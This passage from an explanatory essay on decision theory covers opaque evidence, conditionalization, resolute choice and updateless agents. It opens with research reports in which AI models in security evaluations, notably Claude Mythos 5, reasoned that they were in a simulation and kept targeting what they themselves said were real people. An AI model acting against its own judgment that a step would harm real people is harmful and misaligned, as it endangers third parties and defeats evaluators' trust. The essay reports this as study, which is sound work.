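- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned step would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered this.
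- An unreleased research model took its surroundings to be simulated for most of the run, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

These accounts show that the agents started from a false statement in their instructions and that all three models at some point considered that it might be false, but not that a mistaken belief explains everything that followed. Anthropic writes that when a model recognized a real system and continued anyway, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge, but Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. It also cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

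Mythos 5's reasons for believing it was in a simulation were weak. One was that the systems showed a date in 2026, which a real machine would also have shown. But even better reasons might not have been enough. It had already judged the step unacceptable if the internet was real, so it needed to ask whether the chance of that was small enough given the harm, not just whether a simulation was more likely than not.

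Järviniemi and colleagues tested the link between belief and action more directly, after a separate incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people during one of the institute's own evaluations. They replaced the record of that run with a summary, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the main target was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four pieces of evidence, when they asked it separately about the situation, the model answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued in every sample, even with all 16.

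Five other models also often continued when they had answered, if asked, that continuing would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5. The continued runs were also simulated, so a model that took them to be simulated was right. An explicit instruction affected Mythos 5 far more than the evidence did. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

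## What if an agent cannot tell what it has learned?

The absentminded driver doesn't know which exit he is at, but he knows what he sees, so he can follow a plan that tells him what to do when he sees an exit. An agent with opaque evidence can't always tell what it has learned, so it may not be able to follow even a plan like this.

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) treats an agent's evidence as the strongest claim that its experience allows it to take for granted. Evidence E is transparent if the agent is certain beforehand that it will learn E exactly when E is true, and opaque otherwise. If the payment agent's check always works, the agent will learn "the supplier uses the new account" exactly when that is so, and this evidence is transparent. Once the agent has learned it, it can be sure that it has. With opaque evidence, E can be true while the agent learns something else,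 so an agent that has learned E can't infer from E that E is its evidence.

### The hand and the clock

Zendejas Medina's main example is an old sceptical scenario. A woman is about to open her eyes. She knows that she may or may not see what looks like a hand, and that a demon may produce this appearance when there is no hand. According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, what she learns depends on what is really there:

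| What is there | What she learns |
|---|---|
| A real hand | There is a hand |
| An illusion of a hand | It looks as if there is a hand |
| Nothing like a hand | It doesn't look as if there is a hand |

If the hand is real, she learns that it is there, which rules out the demon. If it is an illusion, she learns only that there seems to be a hand. That would also be true if the hand were real, so for all she knows there is a hand and her evidence is the stronger claim that there is one. Her evidence is opaque only when she sees an illusion. The payment agent that was sure before paying, but unsure after paying and restarting, was in the same position.

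Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, give an everyday example. A man in a café is waiting for an old friend. If the friend walks in, he recognizes the face. If a similar-looking stranger walks in, he can't tell whether it is his friend. He might reason that he would feel sure if it were his friend, so it must be a stranger. But he would first have to notice that he doesn't feel sure, and he may find his own feelings as hard to identify as the stranger's face.

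In Williamson's other example, someone glances from a distance at a clock with one hand and no marks. Suppose the hand can be in any of twelve positions, and a glance rules out every position more than one step from the true one. If the hand is at 10, the viewer learns that it is at 9, 10 or 11. If she knew this was her evidence, she could work out that the hand was at 10, the middle position. But a glance can't give her the exact position, so she can't know what her evidence is. For all she knows, the hand is at 11 and her evidence is "10, 11 or 12". The same reasoning applies to every position of the hand, so her evidence is always opaque.

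### The dispute over opaque evidence

In this debate, externalists think that a rational agent can be unsure what its evidence is, and internalists think it can't. Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* gives a common argument for externalism. All our ways of gathering information sometimes go wrong, and externalists see no reason to make an exception for information about ourselves. For example, someone may feel cold while whatever normally detects this feeling indicates that she doesn't. The claim that she doesn't feel cold is false, so it isn't part of her evidence. But nothing seems wrong to her, so she has no evidence that the claim is missing from her evidence.

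An internalist can say that the woman has the same evidence whether she sees a real hand or an illusion, namely that it looks as if there is a hand. This makes her evidence transparent, but it also means she never simply learns that there is a hand, which brings back the sceptical worry. In the clock case, some internalists deny that the viewer can know exactly how her evidence depends on the position of the clock's hand. Without this knowledge, she can't work out the position even if she knows what her evidence is.

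Internalists also argue that externalism would permit self-deception. The philosopher Bernhard Salow proposed this argument, and Gallow (2018) develops it in *Updating for Externalists* as follows. A woman would like to believe that she is popular, but currently gives this a probability of 1/3. She asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cup 1 and cup 3. The friend must then show her that either cup 1 or cup 3 is empty.

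Suppose all she learns is either "the ball isn't under cup 1" or "the ball isn't under cup 3". If the ball is under cup 2, both claims are true, so the two possible pieces of evidence overlap. Conditionalizing on either one raises her probability that the ball is under cup 2, and therefore her probability that she is popular, from 1/3 to 1/2. If they repeat the procedure, her probability that she is popular rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not she is.

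Internalists explain this by saying that she also learns which cup her friend lifted. If the ball is under cup 3, the friend has to lift cup 1, but if it is under cup 2, the friend lifts cup 1 only half the time. Once she takes this into account, her probability for cup 2 stays at 1/3. This is the Monty Hall problem. Externalists could agree that she learns which cup was lifted and say that opaque evidence occurs only in other cases. But Gallow finds it hard to believe that evidence could overlap in other cases and never in this one. Salow concludes that externalism is false, but Gallow thinks externalists can keep their view if they give up conditionalization.

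### A glance that loses money

Opaque evidence can also lead a conditionalizing agent to lose money. For example, a clock's hand may be in one of only three positions in a row, all equally likely. As before, a glance rules out only positions more than one step from the hand. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the hand is in the middle and loses 0.8 if it isn't.

| True position | Positions left open | Probability of the middle | Expected value of the bet | Choice | Result |
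|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | +0.1 | accept | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | −0.2 | refuse | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1/2 | +0.1 | accept | −0.8 |

The agent accepts the bet exactly when it will lose, so its expected loss is 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. If it doesn't look at the clock, the bet's expected value is −0.2, so the agent refuses and loses nothing. An agent that knew all this beforehand would pay up to 0.53 not to see the clock. It could also avoid the loss by noticing that it was inclined to accept, since that happens only at the ends, but then it would know more about its evidence than the example allows.

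By Good's theorem, free information never lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't apply here because the possible observations overlap, with the middle position belonging to all three sets in the table. At position 1, the agent values the bet by averaging over positions 1 and 2, as if it would make the same choice at both. But at position 2 it has different evidence and refuses the bet, so it never collects the win that made the bet look attractive.

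The agent's probabilities show the same problem. After the glance, its probability for the middle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the true position. The average is 4/9, although the agent started at 1/3. The law of iterated expectation, which allows a planner to work backwards through a tree, requires the average to equal the starting probability. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)*, proves that if an agent's earlier probabilities are the average of its later ones, it knows its own probabilities, and it gives probability 1 to whatever it knows, then its information sets must not overlap, except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero, and it must update by conditionalizing on them. At the clock, the agent violates the first two conditions. It violates the second because at position 1 it gives the middle a probability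 of 1/2 but can't rule out being at position 2, where it would give it 1/3.

Some overlap is harmless. The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that looking never lowers expected utility if

- the agent never rules out the truth;
- whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it;
- any two of its possible sets of open possibilities are either separate or one inside the other.

To see why, take one of these sets, S, and the act that is best on average across S. Some of the possibilities in S may belong to smaller sets inside it. For those, the agent chooses an act for the smaller set, which does at least as well there, on average, as the act for S. Everywhere else in S, the agent takes the act for S. So across S, it does at least as well on average as if it had learned only S. The largest sets don't overlap, so the agent can't do worse overall.

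The hand example meets all three conditions, because "there is a hand" lies inside "it looks as if there is a hand". Suppose the hand is real with probability 0.9 when it looks as if there is one, and a bet wins 1 if the hand is real and loses 12 if it is an illusion. If the woman learned only how things looked, she would refuse the bet, since her expected gain would be 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. With the evidence that externalists ascribe to her, she accepts if the hand is real and refuses if it is an illusion, so she gains an average of 0.9 across the cases where it looks as if there is a hand. The clock violates the last two conditions. For example, when the clock hand is at position 1, the agent knows that it isn't at position 3, but doesn't know that it knows this.

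These conditions protect the woman's expected utility but don't make her later probabilities average to her earlier one. If the hand is real, she becomes certain of it, and if it is an illusion, she stays at 0.9. When it looks as if there is a hand, her average probability that it is real is therefore 0.99, although it is real in only 90% of those cases.

### The dilemma for externalists

The loss at the clock seems to show that an agent with opaque evidence should update in some other way. The two best-known arguments for conditionalization point in the same direction. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that planning to conditionalize leads to the most accurate probabilities, on average. David Lewis argued that an agent that plans to update in any other way will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Both arguments assume transparent evidence. Zendejas Medina reports that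 Matthias Hild in 1998 and Miriam Schoenfield in 2017 extended them to opaque evidence and got a different rule. The extended argument goes like this:

1. Before the agent learns anything, it should prefer the plan with the highest expected accuracy, or the plan that protects it against guaranteed losses.
2. A plan specifies what probabilities to adopt for each event of the form "the agent learns E".
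3. The best such plan is auto-epistemic conditionalization: if the agent learns E, it conditionalizes on the fact that it has learned E.
4. After learning, a rational agent carries out the plan that was best beforehand.
5. An agent that carries out this plan is always certain what it has learned.

So a rational agent is never unsure what its evidence is, and externalism is false. Hild and Schoenfield proved the third step. It holds because there is always exactly one strongest claim that the agent has learned, so events of the form "the agent learns E" never overlap, even when the claims learned do. The plan's expected value therefore splits into separate terms, as in the proof that fresh deliberation agrees with the plan.

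Externalists who accept this kind of argument seem to face a dilemma. If there is no opaque evidence, the original arguments establish conditionalization, but externalism is false. If there is opaque evidence, the extended argument supports auto-epistemic conditionalization, and externalism is again false.

The auto-epistemic plan is attractive because it has a higher average gain, but an agent may not be able to follow it. Suppose the agent loses only 5 on the bet if the hand is an illusion. A conditionalizing agent then accepts the bet whenever it looks as if there is a hand, and gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. An auto-epistemic agent refuses the bet when it sees an illusion, and gains 0.9 on average. But to do so, it has to treat illusions differently from real hands, and when it sees an illusion it can't tell which of the two it is seeing. At the three-position clock, each position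 produces different evidence, so the plan requires the agent to become certain of the exact position after a blurred glance.

Information sets can't represent opaque evidence, so a decision tree can't show which plans are possible when an agent's evidence is opaque. Anyone arguing about which plan is best therefore needs some other reason to count one plan as binding on the agent and dismiss another as wishful thinking.

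### Two readings of "stick to the plan"

Even with transparent evidence, there must be some limit on which plans rationality requires an agent to carry out. The most accurate plan is to be certain of every truth and reject every falsehood, and nobody thinks rationality requires that. Zendejas Medina compares two ways to exclude this plan. An agent that has learned E might have to do what it had judged best on the condition that E is true, or what it had judged best on the condition that it learns E. The difference is easy to miss when E is transparent, because both conditions then hold in the same cases. The extended argument relies on the second requirement, and Zendejas Medina thinks this is its mistake.

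He supports this with an example from poker. A player decides that if she has the best hand at the table, she should raise. The next card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other players' cards, and it looks as if she is behind. Although the condition of her plan is true, she isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that it is true. The woman who sees an illusion is in the same situation. She has learned that it looks as if there is a hand, but not that this is all she has learned, so she can't use the instruction that begins "if this is all you learn".

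Zendejas Medina derives his version of plan coherence from two principles. First, an agent's preferences among plans for p don't change when it learns something that rules out no way for p to be true. Second, an agent whose evidence entails p carries out the plan it prefers for p. Learning E rules out no way for E to be true, so an agent that learns E still prefers the same plan for E. Its evidence entails E, so it carries out that plan. The same reasoning doesn't work for "the agent learns E", because opaque evidence doesn't entail that the agent has learned it.

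An agent can also learn too much to be bound by a plan. Someone who planned to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100 may reconsider if she gets the offer and also learns that the ticket has won. Zendejas Medina thinks a plan binds an agent that has learned that the plan's condition holds and nothing more. He admits that he has no argument against someone who doubts that plans ever bind us, but he offers an example. Suppose a man decides that if it rains, a raincoat will be better than an umbrella. The next morning he takes the umbrella and says he reconsidered because he learned that it is raining. We would rightly ask how the fact that it is raining could change his mind about what to do if it rains.

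This version lets him argue for conditionalization without assuming that evidence is transparent. A plan for what to do if E is true makes a difference only in cases where E is true, so the agent should evaluate it with its probabilities conditional on E. On the usual measures of accuracy, the expected accuracy calculated with any set of probabilities is highest for that set itself. The best plan for E is therefore to adopt the probabilities conditional on E, and an agent that learns E must carry out this plan.

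His second argument doesn't rely on accuracy. Suppose the woman's probability that there is a real hand, given that it looks as if there is one, is 0.9, but she drops to 0.7 when she learns only that it looks that way. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if the hand is real. She now thinks the price is exactly fair, so she may buy or refuse. But beforehand, she preferred the plan of buying if it looked as if there was a hand, because buying in that case was worth 0.2 on average. Plan coherence requires her to buy, which contradicts her being free to refuse. For any probability other than 0.9, some price produces the same contradiction.

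Zendejas Medina holds that a plan binds only an agent that has learned its condition. This may seem odd for an externalist, since externalists think that we can be subject to requirements without knowing it, but Zendejas Medina distinguishes the requirement to be coherent from the agent's own commitments. A woman who intends to drink gin isn't committed to drinking from a particular glass of gin unless she knows that it contains gin. But once an agent has learned E, the best plan for E binds it even if it doesn't know that it has learned E. The agent may therefore be unable to tell what rationality requires of it, which externalists usually accept.

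However, following Zendejas Medina's principle doesn't prevent the loss at the three-position clock. Given that the hand is at 1 or 2, the best plan is to accept the bet, and likewise given that it is at 2 or 3. If the hand could be at any of the three positions, the best plan is to refuse. An agent that follows each plan when it has learned exactly that plan's condition satisfies the principle but still loses 0.53 on average. He recognizes that plans with overlapping conditions can't be combined into one complete plan, so he evaluates each separately. Agents that satisfy his principle are therefore coherent in a weaker sense than those in the earlier proof, whose best choices after each observation together made up the best plan.

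### Planning for one's own mistakes

Another way out of the dilemma is to ask what happens if the agent tries to follow a plan and sometimes fails. Gallow illustrates this with a person in a windowless room, whose probabilities appear on a display outside. A screen in the room shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the button with the same number. Each button changes her probabilities differently. The buttons are close together and her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring one and can't tell when she has. She can choose what each button does but can't make sure she presses the right one.

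Gallow's rule tells her how to set the buttons so that her probabilities will be as accurate as possible on average:

C_e(φ) = Σ_f C(φ | experience shows f) × C(experience shows f | the agent updates as if on e)

Here C is her earlier probabilities and C_e is the ones that button e gives her. In effect, she works out how likely each possible experience is, given that she will update as if on e, and weights her conclusions accordingly. Suppose the numbers represent four equally likely positions on a clock, and she updates on the right one 80% of the time and on each neighbour 10% of the time. The button for position 2 should then make her 80% confident in position 2 and 10% confident in each of its neighbours. On average, her probability for each position stays the same, so she can't use the rule to make herself believe that she is popular.

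The rule also leaves her unsure what she now believes. After updating as if on position 2, she is only 66% confident that she made this update. If she is certain that she will never press the wrong button, the rule becomes auto-epistemic conditionalization. Zendejas Medina objects that, under this rule, only agents that might carry out their plans badly can be unsure of their evidence. In his view, an ideal agent can be unsure too, because its evidence doesn't settle what its evidence is.

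Isaacs and Russell also ask which plan has the best results once we allow for mistakes, but they don't assume that the agent has definite evidence. They model the agent as guessing what situation it is in and then adopting the probabilities it planned for the situation it guessed. The man in the café gives equal probability to his friend and a stranger. He always guesses correctly if it is his friend, but he guesses "friend" half the time if it is a stranger. The table shows the error that different plans lead to, measured as the squared difference between his probability and the truth.

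| Plan | Probability of "friend" planned for a friend | Probability of "friend" planned for a stranger | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore who comes in | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Be certain of the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on the externalist's evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| Isaacs and Russell's best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

If he plans to conditionalize, he will be less accurate than if he ignored who came in, because in a quarter of all cases he will be wrongly certain that he sees his friend. The best plan is to be certain when he sees a stranger, even though his evidence was supposed to be weak in that case, and to remain unsure when he sees his friend. This is because he guesses "stranger" only when it is one, while a third of his guesses of "friend" are wrong.

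Conditionalization does better in the example of the clock with twelve positions. If the viewer's guess is equally likely to be the true position or either of its neighbours, her best plan is to divide her confidence equally among the three positions within one step. Conditionalizing on Williamson's evidence would give the same result. Isaacs and Russell therefore treat evidence as something that may emerge from an analysis of the best plan. No such evidence emerges in the café, because the best plan for seeing a friend is to raise one's confidence from 1/2 to 2/3 without becoming certain of anything new.

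The same approach can prevent the loss at the three-position clock. Suppose the agent's guess is equally likely to be any position within one step of the true one. The probability that the hand is in the middle is 0.4 when the agent guesses an end position and 0.25 when it guesses the middle. The bet is worth taking only if this probability is above 0.44, so the best plan is to refuse the bet whatever the guess. Good's theorem holds again for an agent that plans in this way, because each glance leads to exactly one guess and the agent can always plan to ignore it.

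An internalist might say that the guess is simply the agent's transparent evidence under another name. Isaacs and Russell reply that a guess needn't be a real psychological event. It may just be a device for calculating how an agent's probabilities depend on its plan and on the world, and their model doesn't imply that the agent knows what it has guessed. Some failures also don't fit this pattern. In another of their examples, a man's probability that his brother will get into music school can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If the brother wins a competition, his chance of getting in is 90%. Measured by squared error, it is then better for the man to be certain that his brother will get in, which has an expected error of 0.1, than to stay at 1/2, which has an error of 0.25. Under a logarithmic measure, certainty in a falsehood is infinitely bad, so staying at 1/2 is better. The man's best plan therefore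 depends on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than to be undecided.

Schultheis draws a similar distinction between following a rule and adopting it, which means planning to follow it. She agrees that the original dilemma isn't a problem for externalists. Schoenfield's theorem shows that following auto-epistemic conditionalization would make an agent more accurate than following conditionalization. But an agent that may misidentify its evidence can't be sure of following either rule, and the theorem doesn't show which one it should adopt.

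Schultheis nevertheless argues that the dilemma is real, and gives a new argument for it. The argument concerns an agent that guesses what its evidence is, and then conditionalizes on the claim that this is its evidence and that its guess is right. If the agent is certain to guess correctly, Schoenfield's theorem implies that it can expect to be more accurate with this rule than with ordinary conditionalization. The expected errors of both rules change continuously as the agent becomes less confident of guessing correctly, so the new rule must still be better if the agent is almost certain.

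In the three-position clock, becoming certain of a guess can be better than conditionalization even if the agent isn't very confident that the guess is right. Suppose it guesses the right position with the same probability x wherever the hand is, and is otherwise off by one step. If it becomes certain of its guess, the expected squared error, summed over the three positions, is 2 − 2x. If it adopts conditionalization, the expected error is about 0.61 − 0.06x, so certainty is better when x is above 5/7, or about 71%. Schultheis notes that in some models of the clock, anything above 50% is enough.

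Her argument shows only that another rule beats conditionalization for such agents, and some third rule may beat both. But it avoids Zendejas Medina's objection, because it compares the results an agent can expect from adopting each rule and doesn't require the agent to carry out a plan whose condition it hasn't learned. An externalist who wants to keep conditionalization can still give up the idea that accuracy determines how we should update, and could then still use Zendejas Medina's argument from the price of a ticket.

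### A good disposition but a bad plan

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, defends conditionalization but thinks it is a mistake to call it a plan. We judge a plan by asking how well things will go if we carry it out. A plan for what to believe if E is true is carried out only when we learn E, so we should evaluate it on the assumption that we learn E. This assumption alone replaces conditionalization with the auto-epistemic rule. But carrying out the plan also means adopting the planned belief, so we should assume that too.

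Horowitz gives an example where the additional assumption matters. She is going to buy either a red or a spotted salamander, and she likes her friend to be right, so she buys whichever one the friend believes she will buy. If the friend is undecided, she tosses a coin. The friend learns only that the new pet is a salamander. Staying at 50% seems reasonable, but a plan to become certain that it is red would guarantee a perfectly accurate belief. The example doesn't involve opaque evidence, but Horowitz uses it to show that if we judge plans by their results, we may have to recommend beliefs that look irrational.

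Horowitz proposes that we think of conditionalization as a disposition, which we can evaluate from the outside. She compares three agents. Connie is disposed to conditionalize. Donnie is disposed to adopt beliefs that he considers inaccurate given what he has learned. Super-Connie's beliefs also reflect facts about her situation that she hasn't learned, such as the fact that she has learned E. Connie is more coherent than Donnie. Super-Connie is more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz thinks we should expect people to respond only to what they have learned.

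As Horowitz says, this is close to Zendejas Medina's view. But he thinks we prefer the plan to conditionalize, whereas she thinks we should often prefer to have Super-Connie's beliefs. She thinks his poker example explains from the outside why a rational player doesn't raise, but doesn't show which plan the player prefers. She also avoids his principle that agents must carry out certain plans, because she wants to evaluate the disposition at a single time. She admits that she hasn't worked out in detail how to evaluate dispositions.

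How we evaluate an agent also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If we want to know whether an agent responded reasonably to what it had learned, Horowitz can say that the agent at the three-position clock did, even though it lost money. Someone building an agent can take that loss into account in advance. Isaacs and Russell compare choosing an updating rule to designing a robot, where we have limited parts and want to build the machine that forms the most accurate beliefs. If no available part can detect what the machine has learned, the designer can't give it Super-Connie's disposition, but may still be able to make it refuse the bet after every glance.

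## Should an agent fix one plan at the start and keep to it?

An agent can sometimes foresee that it will want to abandon its plan. Take again the tiger agent that minds listening more once it has heard the tiger. Its plan to listen twice, at a penalty of 1 each time, is worth 2.98 beforehand, but after one reading it will want to leave for 0. It can handle this in three ways:

- It can decide afresh at each step and ignore the coming change. It then listens once, leaves, and ends up with −1.
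- It can predict what it will later choose and pick the best plan that it will actually carry out. Economists call this sophisticated choice and trace it to Strotz. A single reading is useless to an agent that will then leave, so it leaves at once and gets 0.
- It can keep to the best plan although it would now rather leave. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy, resolute choice, in 1990. The agent listens twice, which is worth 2.98 by the utilities it had at the start.

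The second reading is a mistake by the agent's later utilities, and a critic can ask why the agent should serve preferences it no longer has. The case for resolute choice is stronger when the agent's preferences stay the same and someone is predicting its choices. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting what he will do offers to take him to town only if he is going to pay $10,000 on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. If he decides afresh there, he won't pay, so the driver leaves him behind. A sophisticated man foresees that he won't pay, but he is still left behind. A resolute man will pay, so the driver takes him to town and he survives.

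A sophisticated agent can do better if it can bind itself in advance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds a contract to Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. It then takes one box and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. A resolute agent would get $1,000,000 without a contract.

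Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further than resolute choice by having the agent also follow the plan it would have made if it had thought about the problem in time. In the version now called UDT1.1, the agent selects the whole plan with the highest expected utility by its prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation. It then uses what it observes to determine which of the plan's instructions applies, but not to revalue the plan. For the absentminded driver, this means continuing with probability 2/3, which a causal thirder also endorses, by Taylor's theorem.

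### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where this matters. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent had never heard of the game, and it will never meet Omega again.

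Judged from before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying looks like a pure loss. The proof that fresh deliberation agrees with the plan doesn't apply, because the choice after tails also determines what the agent gets after heads.

An updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails. Its defenders say we have to do the same if we want to be the kind of agent that gets the $10,000 when it lands heads. A symmetrical version shows the advantage of paying more clearly. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This doesn't settle the original problem, because an evidential agent that has updated on the coin can pay in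 one version and refuse in the other. It pays in the symmetrical version because paying is evidence that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. It refuses in the original because it already knows it won't get the $10,000.

The case for refusing to pay is that the coin landed tails, so nobody will ever receive the $10,000. An agent may care only about outcomes that, given what it now knows, could still happen to it, and such preferences seem consistent. An agent with these preferences may wish beforehand that it could bind itself to pay, but this doesn't show that it has a reason to pay if it never bound itself.

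Another objection, from a comment on Nesov's post, is that there could just as well be a predictor that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting this predictor instead of Omega. A plan to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a plan to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't reply that it has in fact met Omega and has no reason to expect the other predictor, because it isn't supposed to revalue its plan based on whom it has met. It can only reply that its prior already made Omega more likely. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the prior, and it is unclear how early or how ignorant the agent should imagine itself to be when it chooses its plan.

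Updateless agents don't always pay, either. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of having termites, and termites would cost the owner $10,000. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $100 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on getting the letter. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would show that there are no termites. But planning to pay doesn't make termites less likely, and an owner with that plan gets the letter 99% of the time. The plan to pay has an expected loss of $199, compared with $100 for the plan to refuse, so an updateless agent refuses.

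### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole plan

Everitt and colleagues show that evidential decision theory can be extended to many steps in two ways. When predicting its next observation, an agent can condition on its next action only, or on that action and everything it plans to do later. The second way treats the whole plan as evidence, so it might seem to lead to updateless plans. Causal decision theory has only one extension, because setting a later action by intervention gives no evidence about an earlier event.

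Their example involves a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. At the start, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Later, it may meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole plan treats its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is less likely to be infected, so it sees less reason to go to the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't use this evidence until it meets the kitten, and it prefers to see the doctor. The first agent's reasoning looks like wishful thinking, since deciding not to pet a kitten doesn't remove the parasite.

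Both agents condition on everything they have observed so far, so neither is updateless. Both also calculate the value of a plan backwards from the last step, so each later action must be the best one when the time comes to take it. Everitt and colleagues regard a change of mind as a planning error, in which the agent wrongly predicted its own actions. This way of planning, called sophisticated choice, also stops the plan-conditioning agent from planning an absurd, improbable action in case of rain just to make rain less likely, because the agent wouldn't carry out that action if it did rain.

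Both evidential agents behave differently from an updateless (UDT) agent when they can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. They avoid looking, because after seeing the contents they would take both boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen this. An updateless agent can look safely, since it takes one box whatever it sees.

### A plan too large to write down

So far, the agent has been able to compare all its plans, but the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of observations. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions before each of n observations, and each observation has two possible values. Each plan must then specify an action for every possible sequence of fewer than n observations.

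| Observations | Situations needing an instruction | Plans without randomizing | Pairs of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 961 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 1.05 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | a number with 315,653 digits | 1.1 trillion |

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a sequence of posts about adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, estimates the number of situations as 2ⁿ. The exact number is 2ⁿ − 1, or about twice that if the agent also acts after the last observation. A computer could store an instruction for each of a million situations, but it could not compare all the possible sets of instructions.

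Even unlimited storage would leave a deeper problem, because a plan does not cover all the information that affects what an agent does. Diffractor distinguishes plannable information, for which the agent can list its reactions in advance ("if the check shows the new account, pay it"), from unplanned information. To choose its plan, the payment agent had to calculate that one plan was worth 2.6 and another 2. These numbers work like observations, because the agent would have acted differently if they had come out differently. But they come from computing rather than from the environment, and the plan contains no instruction for them.

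The agent could add such instructions, for example "if the calculation gives 2.6, do this". But the list would then be far longer, and choosing its entries would require further calculations whose results the agent also hadn't planned for. This doesn't come up in textbook problems because they state all the probabilities and payoffs. An agent that has to estimate them must do some thinking before it can choose a good plan, and by then it is no longer completely ignorant.

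An earlier post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes a related problem. An agent knows whether a mathematical statement is true, but a far more powerful predictor does not. If the statement is false, the agent chooses between two sums. If it is true, the agent gets a large reward, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the smaller sum had the statement been false. This is counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. An agent that acts on what it has computed will take the larger sum if the statement is false, so it will miss the reward if the statement is true.

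### What UDT1.01 does with unplanned information

In Diffractor's proposal, UDT1.01, the agent chooses actions one at a time instead of searching for the best complete plan. At each point, it estimates what would happen if it were slightly more likely to take each available action, and takes the action with the best estimated result.

For example, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. The plan is worth

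0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4. An agent that expects to fight with a probability below 1/4 estimates that fighting more would be better, so it fights. If it expects to fight more often than that, it takes the safe option. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they settle near 1/4, and it fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

The agent must also decide whose estimates to use, because its earlier and later selves may disagree about what an action affects. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides an action's effects into three groups. For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on its own past, which arise because somebody predicted the action, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know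 which branch it would be in. The reason given is that the beliefs should come from the most recent self that could still have made a commitment and had not yet seen how things turned out. An earlier self would rather have postponed the decision until it knew more, and a later one would no longer care about the branches it had ruled out.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent thus asks how strongly it believed, before the toss, that paying on tails would bring it the prize on heads. If paying raises the chance of the prize by x, the expected gain is 0.5 × x × $10,000 and the expected loss is 0.5 × $100, so it should pay if x is above 1%. The agent weighs such considerations against others and doesn't treat them as binding, so it could refuse if paying turned out to have some terrible effect that its earlier self hadn't expected.

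A fourth term corrects for cases where the earlier self expects the later one to misjudge the situation. An agent should usually decide later, because it will know more, and Diffractor sketches a proof that a logical inductor comes to believe this. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves those probabilities over time. The proof assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but is too simple to predict a later choice, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong. The fourth term accounts for the extra value that committing early can have in such cases.

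Diffractor claims that if an agent replaces a small part of what it does after some history of observations with UDT1.01, it expects to do at least as well as if it had used any other algorithm for that part. The claim covers every history and every rule for which algorithm the agent runs on its unplanned information. It is weaker than a claim that UDT1.01 finds the best plan, because an agent may have a poor plan that no small change can improve, like the agent that stores both halves of a file on the worse server.

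The result also relies on assumptions that Diffractor finds worryingly strong. Diffractor had said the algorithm would appear in the eighth of ten planned posts, but in December 2025 the index of the sequence listed only the first five. The claim is therefore best read as a research proposal.

### Keeping the other branches in the calculation

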